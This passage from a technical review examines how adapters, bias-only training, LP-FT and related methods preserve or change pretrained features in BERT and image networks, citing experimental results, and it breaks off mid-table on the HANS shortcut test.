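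3. Multiply by a second matrix, $W_{\text{up}}$, and add a bias, which gives $d$ numbers again.
4. Add the result to the original $h$.

As a formula,

$$a(h) = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}h + b_{\text{down}}) + b_{\text{up}}.$$

Each matrix has $md$ entries, and the biases have $m$ and $d$, so an adapter has $2md + d + m$ weights. BERT-Large has $d = 1024$, so an adapter with $m = 64$ has 2 × 64 × 1,024 + 1,024 + 64 = 132,160 weights. Each of the 24 layers contains two adapters, one after the attention step and one after the feedforward step, which add 6.3 million weights in total, or about 1.9% of BERT-Large's 330 million. Houlsby and colleagues report 2.1%, which includes the head and the layer normalization (a scale and a shift for each activation) that they also train.

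The adapters' weights start close to zero, so each adapter starts close to the identity and training begins from a network that behaves like the pretrained one. Houlsby and colleagues found that larger starting weights reduced accuracy, and that training could fail if the adapters started too far from the identity. *AdapterTune* (2026) describes a version for vision transformers that starts exactly at the identity, with $W_{\text{up}}$ at zero and $W_{\text{down}}$ at small random values. If both matrices and $b_{\text{down}}$ started at zero, neither matrix would receive a gradient, so both would stay at zero.

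Houlsby and colleagues tested their adapters on GLUE (a set of sentence-understanding tasks that includes MNLI), 17 other classification tasks, and SQuAD, where the network must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Share of weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, best adapter size for each task | 80.4 | 80.0 | 3.6% |
| GLUE, $m = 64$ throughout | 80.4 | 79.6 | 2.1% |
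| 17 other tasks | 73.7 | 73.3 | 1.14% |
| SQuAD, $m = 64$ | 90.7 | 90.4 | 2% |
| SQuAD, $m = 2$ | 90.7 | 89.9 | 0.1% |

Where the trained weights are matters more than how many there are. On MNLI, fine-tuning only BERT-Base's top layer trained about 9 million weights and reached 77.8% accuracy. Adapters in every layer had about 2 million weights and reached 83.7%, compared with 84.4% for full fine-tuning. But when Houlsby and colleagues deleted the trained adapters from the lowest five layers, MNLI accuracy barely changed. This agrees with the finding that an image network's lower layers are the most general.

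### Training only the biases

In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) added no modules and froze all of BERT except its bias terms, the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum. They trained those along with a new head. The biases make up 0.09% of BERT-Base's parameters. The table gives validation scores for MNLI, for RTE (a similar task with only 2,500 training examples) and for GLUE as a whole.

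| Trained part of BERT-Base, besides the head | MNLI | RTE | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| A random 0.09% of weights | 78.3 | 62.9 | 78.5 |
| Biases | 81.4 | 72.3 | 82.4 |
| Everything | 83.5 | 70.5 | 82.3 |

Ben-Zaken and colleagues take this as support for the idea that fine-tuning mainly exposes what the network learned in pretraining. Their results fit that idea best when data is scarce. Full fine-tuning did better on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and overtook BitFit on SQuAD as the training set grew. Agrawal and colleagues had found the same dependence on data in image networks. The tie on GLUE is also not exact, since BitFit averaged 80.9 on the test sets with BERT-Large, against 81.5 and 81.8 in two earlier reports of full fine-tuning.

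The biases can have such an effect, despite being so few, partly because some of them change which tokens an attention head draws from. The head computes a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$ for each position, and the product $q_i^\top k_j$ determines how much position $i$ draws from position $j$. Adding a constant $b$ to every key adds $q_i^\top b$ to all of position $i$'s scores equally, so position $i$ still draws the same share from each position. This is why the key biases did not change during training. Adding $b$ to every query adds $b^\top k_j$, which differs between positions, so the head draws more from certain kinds of token whatever the query. The query biases were among those that changed most, as were the biases that set how easily neurons in the feedforward layers respond. Training only these two kinds, 0.04% of the weights, gave an average score of 81.1.

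This is close to what the reweighting account describes, because every neuron still combines its inputs in the old proportions. *LayerNorm* (2024) trained even less of the network, only the scales and shifts of layer normalization. With BERT-Large, this method nearly matched BitFit with a fifth as many trained weights. Houlsby and colleagues had found that the same method lost about 4% on MNLI with BERT-Base, so the result may depend on network size or learning rate.

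### A random slice with 207 dimensions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers training needs to adjust if it can still move every weight. They write the network's $D$ weights as

$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d).$$

Here $\theta_0^D$ holds the pretrained weights, $\theta^d$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers that start at zero, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that turns those $d$ numbers into $D$ weight changes. For a network with four weights and $d = 1$, $P$ might be the list (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8). If training sets the one trainable number to 0.1, the weights change by 0.05, −0.12, 0.03 and 0.08. Training can move the weights only along this random line. With $d = 200$, it can move them anywhere in a random 200-dimensional slice of the weight space.

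The intrinsic dimension, $d_{90}$, is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a BERT variant with improved pretraining, it was 207 on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, and 774 on QQP, a much larger set of paired questions. For BERT-Base, it was 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. These numbers are small for networks with hundreds of millions of weights, but the 90% threshold is generous. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%, which allows an error rate of 23.5% instead of 15%.

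Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, even though pretraining used no data from those tasks. The threshold was 90% of each checkpoint's own score with full fine-tuning, so as the network improved, it reached a higher threshold with fewer trainable parameters. Larger pretrained models also tended to have a lower $d_{90}$. These results later encouraged researchers to fine-tune large language models with low-rank updates.

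Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as a way of compressing tasks, since a network that recognizes paraphrases takes less than a kilobyte to describe once one has the pretrained weights. This is compatible with feature reuse but doesn't show it, because the projection moves all the weights at once, in random directions, and does nothing to keep any particular feature intact. A low $d_{90}$ shows that good solutions are plentiful around the pretrained weights, which one would also expect on the better-start view. There is also no $d_{90}$ for random weights to compare it with. The earliest checkpoints have no $d_{90}$ on some tasks, either because fine-tuning them failed to beat guessing the most common answer or because training in the slice was unstable.

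### Frozen weights can compute new features

Adapters and BitFit leave most weights fixed, but features can still change because they depend on activations as well as weights. Once the first adapter changes the activations, every frozen layer above it receives inputs it never received in pretraining and can compute something new.

Changing even one bias can have a large effect. In *K for the Price of 1*, Mudrakarta, Sandler and colleagues (2018) construct a four-layer network with a single input. Its output lies between 0.2 and 0.4 for four separate ranges of that input. Lowering one first-layer bias from 0 to −0.425, with all other parameters fixed, leaves only one such range, so the network groups its inputs differently.

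The added modules may also solve the task themselves. *Input-Tuning* (2022) warns that a small transformer used to adapt the inputs of a frozen language model could do most of the task itself, so the method uses a weaker module that processes each token separately. BERT's bottleneck adapters do the same. Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another requires combining information from both, and only the frozen attention layers can do that. The adapters can still influence which tokens those layers combine, because they change the activations used to compute queries and keys.

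### Useful accuracy from random features

A more serious problem for the inference is that a frozen network can be useful even if it has learned nothing. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) gave ResNets random weights, froze them all, including the output layer, and trained only the scale and shift that batch normalization applies to each channel.

A 110-layer network trained in this way classified 69.5% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly, although training had adjusted only 8,300 of its weights, or 0.48%. Random guessing would give 10%, and training all the weights gave 93.3%. Accuracy depended heavily on how many random features were available, rising from 48% in a 14-layer network to 82% in an 866-layer one. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network had the correct class among its five best guesses for 32% of photographs.

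Frankle and colleagues also found that 27% of the scales in the 110-layer network ended within 0.01 of zero, and that setting scales this small to exactly zero didn't affect accuracy. Training had kept the useful random features and switched off many of the others, much as pruning would. When the team trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the scale and shift, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower.

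In BitFit, as in the random network, training a tiny share of the weights raises accuracy a lot, and training the biases works better than training a random selection of weights. Because a random network shows this pattern too, we can't conclude from it that the frozen features were learned. The level of accuracy is better evidence. BitFit roughly matched full fine-tuning, while the 110-layer random network scored 24 points lower than the same network with all its weights trained.

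### The same modules on pretrained and random networks

Separating feature reuse from the flexibility of a large frozen network requires freezing two copies of the same architecture, one with pretrained weights and one with random weights, and giving both the same modules, data and training time. The random copy's performance comes from the architecture and the modules, so only the difference between the two copies can count as evidence of reuse. Part of that difference may come from better weight statistics, so a third copy should have random weights with the same means and variances as the pretrained weights.

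Rosenfeld and Tsotsos compared pretrained and random copies in *Incremental Learning Through Deep Adaptation* (2017), the same year that residual adapters appeared. Their method builds each new filter as a weighted sum of the frozen filters in its layer. They used VGG-B, a smaller relative of VGG16, and the last column shows its accuracy when they trained every weight from scratch.

| Dataset | Random, frozen | ImageNet, frozen | All weights trained |
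|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Traffic signs | 90.9 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| House numbers | 90.4 | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| Caltech-256 photographs | 84.6 | 92.2 | 88.2 |
| Pedestrians | 91.3 | 98.7 | 92.9 |
| Handwritten characters | 80.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Plankton | 61.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Sketches | 42.7 | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Average | 76.3 | 86.5 | 87.3 |

ImageNet features added 10 points on average, but less than one point on handwritten characters. A frozen network pretrained on pictures of pedestrians averaged 75%, slightly worse than random weights, so learned features can be too narrow to be useful.

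However, the method makes it easier for the random network to do well. The first layer has 64 filters with only 27 weights each (3 × 3 pixels in three colours). The modules can almost certainly combine 64 random filters into any filter of that size, so freezing the first layer doesn't restrict the network. Freezing does restrict it in higher layers, where each filter has many more weights.

Mudrarkarta and colleagues also compared pretrained and random frozen weights, but trained fewer weights inside the network. They took a small convolutional network trained to detect objects in COCO photographs, then trained only a new head and the scales and biases to classify ImageNet. Accuracy was 47.8%, against 20% when the frozen weights were random. Training only the head gave 29.2% and 0%, respectively. Most of the accuracy here depended on pretraining, as one would expect when both tasks involve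 everyday photographs.

In the best-known test on transformers, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, a text generator, and trained about 0.1% of the weights on seven tasks unrelated to English. On CIFAR-10, the frozen GPT-2 scored 68.2% and a frozen random transformer 61.7%. On ListOps, which requires evaluating nested operations on lists of digits, they scored 38.4% and 34.3%. On handwritten digits they scored 98.0% and 91.7%, but a linear classifier on the raw pixels reaches about 92%, so the random transformer contributed nothing. Pretraining on English helped on six of the seven tasks, usually by a few points. It would probably help more on a text task, since these tasks are so far from language.

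Recent versions of the test favour pretraining more clearly. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers of Gemma 4, a large language model, with six random layers of the same width. The random layers did worse at copying, addition and predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change by a fixed rule. On the automaton, the random layers' training loss was never better than guessing in 50,000 steps. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) added identical adapters to a pretrained physics network and a random one. On one benchmark, the error was 4.7 with pretrained weights and 35.8 with random ones. Training all the pretrained weights reduced it to 1.2, so the frozen features helped a lot there but were not enough.

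Neither Houlsby and colleagues nor Ben-Zaken and colleagues report this comparison for BERT. The closest result is a "no BERT" baseline that Houlsby and colleagues built for their 17 extra tasks by searching through thousands of smaller networks. It averaged 72.7%, only 0.6 points below the adapters, but it used pretrained text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words or passages), so it doesn't show how well random weights would do. It does suggest that many of those tasks are too easy to test whether a network needs BERT's features. MNLI would be a better test. A BERT with random weights and trained biases would probably score far below 81% on it, because the network would start with no information about what words mean, and training the biases could change very little about how it represents them.

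## Does training the output layer first prevent the damage?

Adapters protect the pretrained weights by never changing them. If the harm in full fine-tuning comes from starting with a random head, freezing the weights is unnecessary, and LP-FT should be enough to protect the features. Later experiments only partly support this.

### How much damage remains

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) tested the features directly. They fine-tuned CLIP on one of ten image datasets, froze it, and fitted new linear heads for the other datasets. Because these heads are new, any loss of accuracy compared with the original CLIP comes from the features.

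The experiments compared two starting heads for fine-tuning, one built from written class names and one trained by linear probing. Fine-tuning on house numbers lowered accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 11.1 points with the class-name head and 8.7 with the probed head. For traffic signs, the losses were 5.9 and 0.9 points. Over all ten fine-tuning datasets, the losses averaged 4.4 points with the class-name head and 2.6 with the probed head, so probing first prevented about two fifths of the damage.

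A class-name head is already a sensible starting point, so Mukhoti and colleagues also tested random heads, using four vision transformers that had no text network to supply class names. Fine-tuning with a random head lowered accuracy on other datasets by 1.9 to 5.1 points. Probing first reduced these losses by only 15% to 31%, so most of the damage came from something other than the random head.

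*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for LP-FT than for full fine-tuning. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their data, and each client can then fine-tune it on its own data. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning gave 64.9% accuracy on a client's own images and 42.5% on the other clients' images. LP-FT gave 68.5% and 57.5%, and it changed the features less.

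On pictures of digits, Chen and colleagues found that LP-FT did better on other clients' data even at the same training loss, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come simply from fitting the client's own data less closely. They held the training loss near a fixed level by reversing the training steps whenever it fell too low.

However, both methods in these experiments started from the shared model's head, which had already learned from all the clients, rather than from a random head. Full fine-tuning can evidently do harm whenever the head fits the new data imperfectly, even if the head is good in general.

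Training the head first hardly helped when clients had very different mixes of classes. On CIFAR-10, both methods reached 87% to 90% accuracy on a client's own images but only 17% to 18% on other clients' images. Presumably a head trained mostly on a few classes learns to predict only those classes, no matter how well the features are preserved.

### The error and the size of the head

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the theory from linear networks to transformers. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes a network's output for another. When the weights move little during training, the kernel stays nearly constant, so the network learns almost like a linear model and its training is much easier to analyze.

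In this approximation, a training step changes the features $\phi(x)$ of an input by

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_i K(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top \delta_i .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting head, and $K(x,x_i)$ is the kernel of the pretrained layers. The error $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct answer for training input $x_i$ and the network's predicted probabilities.

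Linear probing makes the error $\delta_i$ smaller. With ten classes, an untrained head gives each class a probability of about 10%, and the error has length $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2} = 0.95$. If a trained head gives 91% to the correct class and 1% to each of the others, the length is 0.095, so the features start to change a tenth as fast.

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, call the average length of this error the "energy" available for changing the features. A head that fits the training data perfectly leaves no energy, which is ideal only if the features are already perfect. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on STL, validation accuracy was highest if they stopped training the head before it converged. The test was in-distribution, so it doesn't show how long to train the head for the best OOD accuracy.

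They also fine-tuned copies of a small digit classifier after seven different amounts of head training, then combined every head with every set of features to make 49 networks. Features from runs with little or no head training worked badly with the other heads. Features from runs with longer head training worked almost equally well with any head from those runs. This supports the idea that fine-tuning from a poor head changes the features in ways that suit only the head trained alongside them.

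Tomihari and Sato add that the size of the head, $V_0$, matters. Doubling it doubles the change in the features and also doubles the effect of any feature change on the output, so the output changes four times as much. The features therefore need to move only half as far to change the output by a given amount.

Linear probing greatly increases the norm of the head because a larger norm raises the predicted probabilities of the correct labels, and so lowers the loss, once the head classifies most examples correctly. On RTE, probing increased the norm of RoBERTa's head from 0.78 to 31, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.78. The features moved 21.6 units under full fine-tuning and 4.7 under LP-FT.

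When Tomihari and Sato artificially enlarged the starting head, the features moved less in both methods, even though ordinary fine-tuning starts from a random head. Features can therefore stay nearly still for reasons unrelated to the quality of the head, which makes small feature movement weaker evidence for the original explanation of LP-FT. Tomihari and Sato's analysis treats fine-tuning as a single pass with a constant kernel, which only roughly describes networks whose features move as much as RoBERTa's did.

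A large head can also make a network overconfident. On RTE, the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy was 21.7 points for LP-FT and 21.2 for full fine-tuning, so the large head can't be the main cause of the gap. Temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by one constant, reduced the gaps to 5.5 and 5.1 points without changing any answers.

### A teacher with one new feature

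In the simulations of Boursier and Flammarion, where LP-FT only delayed the damage, a fixed "teacher" network generates the right answers, and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. The teacher computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{21} a_i^\star \max(0,\; w_i^\star \cdot x)$$

from 500 random input numbers. The student starts with 20 of the teacher's 21 features and a spare neuron with tiny random weights, which has to learn the last one. Distortion, meaning the error that remains after refitting the output weights to a teacher with only the old features, is zero at this point.

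LP-FT's test error was lowest after about 160 passes through the data, when it hadn't yet learned the new feature. By pass 5,000 it had partly learned the feature, but its test error was higher because the old features had deteriorated about as much as under full fine-tuning. An angle of only 4 degrees between the old and new weights (a cosine similarity of about 99.7%) was enough to do harm.

The method that worked best kept the head's learning rate a thousand times higher than the features' throughout training ($10^{-2}$ against $10^{-5}$), so the head readjusts almost immediately after each small change in the features. In LP-FT, the head is well fitted only at the start of the second stage, and the old features move while it readjusts.

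The student can still learn the new feature at the slow learning rate because the spare neuron is so small. Its output weight grows large to compensate, which strengthens the neuron's training signal, and a small neuron also needs less movement to change direction. In the idealized theory, a neuron's turning speed is inversely proportional to the square of its length. A neuron a thousand times shorter than the others turns a million times faster, so it can learn the missing feature before the old ones have noticeably moved.

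This advantage depends on having spare neurons, and the method needs many more passes than LP-FT to reach its best result. When Boursier and Flammarion pretrained a student normally instead of giving it the correct features, LP-FT still caused some distortion, but less than full fine-tuning. In the closest test on real images, Kumar and colleagues made the head learn only ten times as fast as the other layers and got slightly worse OOD accuracy than with LP-FT. The simulations therefore show that LP-FT can fail when the task requires a new feature, but not how often it does in image networks.

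### Digits on top of photographs

Even if LP-FT kept the features intact, the network might still use the wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) compared the three methods on OOD images and on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. They used CKA to measure how similar the features remained to the pretrained ones.

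| Dataset | Measure | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OOD accuracy | 81.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| | Corrupted images | 69.1 | 74.3 | 69.2 |
| | CKA | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Living-17 | OOD accuracy | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 |
| | Corrupted images | 70.1 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| | CKA | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| DomainNet | OOD accuracy | 80.1 | 45.2 | 79.9 |
| | Corrupted images | 60.2 | 51.9 | 63.4 |
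| | CKA | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning changed the features most and was also the most robust to corruption. On STL, full fine-tuning scored 89.6%, against 87.8% for LP-FT and 81.9% for linear probing. Kumar and colleagues had found full fine-tuning the worst of the three on STL with the same kind of pretrained network, so their result seems to depend on the training settings.

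LP-FT wasn't consistently better calibrated either. On Living-17, its predicted probabilities were the most accurate of the three for in-distribution images and the least accurate for OOD images. It also needed very low learning rates and frozen batch normalization to perform acceptably, so the protection came only partly from training the head first.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature, explains some of what distortion doesn't. To test this, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit that usually matched its class, so most birds, for example, came with a 2. They then tested the networks on STL pictures joined to random digits, so only the picture indicated the class. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

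| Digits that matched in training | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 | 10.6 |

Full fine-tuning made the network rely heavily on the digits, and LP-FT largely prevented this. Pretraining still helped under full fine-tuning, since the network trained from scratch scored close to chance. Trivedi and colleagues also trained the first-stage head on perturbed features, so that it couldn't depend on a few easy ones. On ordinary CIFAR-10, this raised LP-FT's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.2% to 74.4%, while CKA stayed at 0.78. Since the overall distortion was the same, the improvement must have come from a change in which features the network used.

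### Good features under a bad head

The low scores with random digits could mean that full fine-tuning damaged the picture features, or only that the head gave them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish between these explanations by replacing the head after fine-tuning. In their main example, Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, water or land.

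They fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on these pictures, froze it, and trained a new linear head on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The two text tasks use BERT. In MNLI, words like "never" often appear in sentence pairs labeled as contradictions. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, mentions of certain social groups often appear in comments labeled toxic.

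| Task | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Hair colour in CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 |

The new head was trained on balanced data, but it could use only what the frozen features encoded. The fine-tuned networks must therefore have encoded much more about birds and hair than their original heads used. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background correctly classified at least 94% of each kind of bird when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. With the original backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%.

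One exception was a version of the digit test that used small networks trained from scratch. If the digits had matched the labels perfectly in training, a new head couldn't distinguish cars from trucks well, probably because the network had never learned that harder feature properly.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that even methods designed to train the whole network against such shortcuts mostly improve the head. On Waterbirds, one of these methods raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 90.6%. With new heads, the specially trained network scored 90.0% and the ordinary one 91.1%. This is good evidence for the reweighting account, at least in the last layer, because changing the weights on existing features was enough to correct the behaviour.

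To decide between damaged features and a badly fitted head, one needs the same test on the features from before fine-tuning. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the pretrained features with a head fitted to balanced or OOD data, $A_1$ the accuracy of the fine-tuned features with a head fitted to the same data, and $A$ the accuracy of the fine-tuned network with its own head. Then

$$A_0 - A = (A_0 - A_1) + (A_1 - A).$$

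The first bracket measures damage to the features, and the second measures the loss caused by the head. For Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues report an $A_0$ of 88.2%. Combined with the figures in the table, this splits the total loss of 13.3 points into −4.7 from the features and 18.0 from the head. The negative value means that fine-tuning improved the features. It also did so for every network they tried on three other image datasets. One of these was a version of the satellite images on which Kumar and colleagues had seen full fine-tuning do worse than linear probing.

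Kumar and colleagues fitted their heads only to in-distribution images, so their OOD losses combine both brackets. Fitting new heads to labelled OOD images, on the features from before and after fine-tuning, would separate the two brackets. A positive first bracket wouldn't prove that fine-tuning had removed the information, because a more complex head might recover what a linear one can't.

Mukhoti and colleagues measured a version of the first bracket on other tasks and found that the features did get worse. This is compatible with the Waterbirds result, because the training and test pictures in Waterbirds show the same kinds of birds, so fine-tuning should preserve the features that distinguish them. Living-17 is closer to the tasks Mukhoti and colleagues studied, because its training images contain no polar bears. Fine-tuning therefore probably damages the features there, and a new head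 would probably recover only part of the lost accuracy.

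## Do BERT's linguistic features survive fine-tuning, and are they used?

Merchant and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned BERT, like the networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds, encodes features that it doesn't use. Probes had found parts of speech, syntax and other linguistic properties in the pretrained network, but fine-tuned versions often made mistakes that using syntax should prevent. Fine-tuning might have erased these features, or the network might still encode them without relying on them.

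The experiments fine-tuned BERT-Base on MNLI, on SQuAD and on dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In "The doctor saw the lawyer", "doctor" and "lawyer" both depend on "saw". Two kinds of diagnostic probe tested which linguistic properties the activations still encoded. RSA and two kinds of ablation (disabling or removing part of a network) tested which layers had changed and which needed to change.

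### Probe scores before and after fine-tuning

An edge probe is a small neural network that predicts a linguistic label from the frozen activations for one or two words or phrases. The table gives the probe's score out of 100 on the pretrained BERT, and the change in that score for two baselines and the three fine-tuned networks. One baseline is a BERT with random weights. The other uses only BERT's word embeddings, before any transformer layer processes them.

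| Property | Pretrained | Random weights | Embeddings only | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −9.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −12.9 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical dependency | 95.5 | −18.2 | −15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Type of named entity | 96.2 | −10.0 | −6.6 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −15.0 | −13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
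| Coreference | 95.7 | −6.2 | −5.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Properties of participants in an event | 84.6 | −12.2 | −6.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relation between two nouns | 79.5 | −40.5 | −20.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Of the 24 changes, ten are drops of 0.5 to 2 points, seven are smaller drops, four are larger drops and three are gains, though Merchant and colleagues describe most of the changes as drops of 0.5 to 2 points. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights changes a score by about 0.7 points, so many of the changes may be noise.

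The baselines matter because the probe can learn part of each task without pretrained features. Even with random weights in BERT, it scores 84 on parts of speech. A fairer measure of the loss is therefore the share of the pretrained network's lead over the better baseline that fine-tuning removes. By this measure, the largest loss is in semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD, which removed about a fifth of the lead (2.9 of 13.6 points). On average, MNLI removed about 7% of the lead and SQuAD about 11%. Fine-tuning still causes no catastrophic forgetting of linguistic features, but some of the losses are more substantial than the raw scores indicate.

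The second kind of probe, called structural, looks for whole syntax trees. It learns one matrix $M$ such that, for the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ of any two words in a sentence, the squared distance

$$\|M(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

approximates the number of steps between the words in the dependency tree. In the example above, "doctor" and "lawyer" are two steps apart, and the first "the" is three steps from "lawyer". A single matrix has much less capacity to work out syntax for itself than a neural network has. After fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, the structural probe's scores fell slightly, mostly in the last layer. After parsing they rose, from about layer 5 upward.

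### Which layers change, and which need to

Merchant and colleagues measured where fine-tuning changed the network by computing the RSA score between each fine-tuned layer and its pretrained version on Wikipedia sentences. The lowest layers hardly changed on any task. After MNLI, even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84. After SQuAD, the activations stayed close to the pretrained ones through layer 7 and then diverged quickly. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the network most, starting at layer 4 or 5.

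RSA can't show whether these changes matter for the task, so they also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning and measured task performance. On MNLI, performance didn't fall much until they froze the last two layers as well. On SQuAD, it fell clearly once three or fewer layers could change, and on parsing it fell with fewer layers frozen than on either of the other tasks. In a second ablation, they removed the upper layers and attached the head lower down. They report that three layers were enough for performance comparable to the full network's on MNLI and five on SQuAD, but parsing needed more.

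The parsing result is a problem for the reweighting account. Syntax is among the features that probes recover most easily from pretrained BERT, so fine-tuning for parsing should need only small adjustments near the output. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a parse tree takes several layers of processing, but they leave the conflict unresolved.

Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, had already gone further and frozen every layer. They fed a learned weighted average of all of BERT's layers into a large new network designed for each task, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning. MRPC is the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and STS-B is the task of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

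| Task | Frozen BERT, large task network | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities in news | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| MRPC | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| STS-B | 82.9 | 87.1 |

The tie on MNLI is striking because Ben-Zaken and colleagues got only 42.4% from a frozen BERT with a simple head. The pretrained activations evidently contain the information needed for MNLI, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing. In full fine-tuning, BERT's own layers learn to do that processing.

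Peters and colleagues attribute the gaps on MRPC and STS-B to BERT's pretraining, which resembled these tasks because it included predicting whether one sentence follows another. The gaps may also arise because each dataset has only a few thousand training examples, which puts a large, randomly initialized task network at a disadvantage.

They also trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict the task's labels. Fine-tuning improved its performance at every layer, including the low layers that hardly change according to RSA. These findings are compatible if fine-tuning makes a small change in exactly the direction that helps predict the labels, but then a high RSA score doesn't rule out changes that matter.

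### Labels that move apart

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines how fine-tuning rearranges the model's activations. It groups the activations of labelled words into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels, and the distance between two clusters shows how much room the classifier has between them.

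In the smallest BERT that Zhou and Srikumar tested, which has two layers, words from 17 parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 after. In BERT-Base, the words formed 17 clusters even before fine-tuning. Although the labels were already separable, fine-tuning still pushed every label further from its nearest neighbour. Zhou and Srikumar think that wider gaps help a classifier to generalize.

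They also compared the gaps between labels before and after fine-tuning and found correlations above 0.5 even in the higher layers. They conclude that fine-tuning changes these layers only "slightly". This is generous, because at a correlation of 0.5 the old gaps account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

To study features that the fine-tuning task doesn't need, Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-Base on one task, froze it, and trained a probe to classify the meanings of prepositions into 40 functions.

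| Fine-tuned on | Probe accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | 89.6 |
| Preposition role, a similar task | 88.5 |
| Part of speech | 83.2 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, and fine-tuning on it moved all 40 preposition functions closer to their neighbours. So fine-tuning can weaken a linguistic feature when the distinction doesn't matter for the new task. MNLI and SQuAD may preserve more because they put less pressure on the network to merge linguistic categories. However, Zhou and Srikumar used a learning rate of 0.0003, ten times the rate Merchant and colleagues used for parsing, so ordinary fine-tuning might do less damage.

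### Swapped subjects and objects

These probes show that a feature is available, not that it influences the network's answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined the answers to test whether networks trained on MNLI take shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

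| Shortcut: the first sentence entails the second if the second is | A pair for which this is wrong | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
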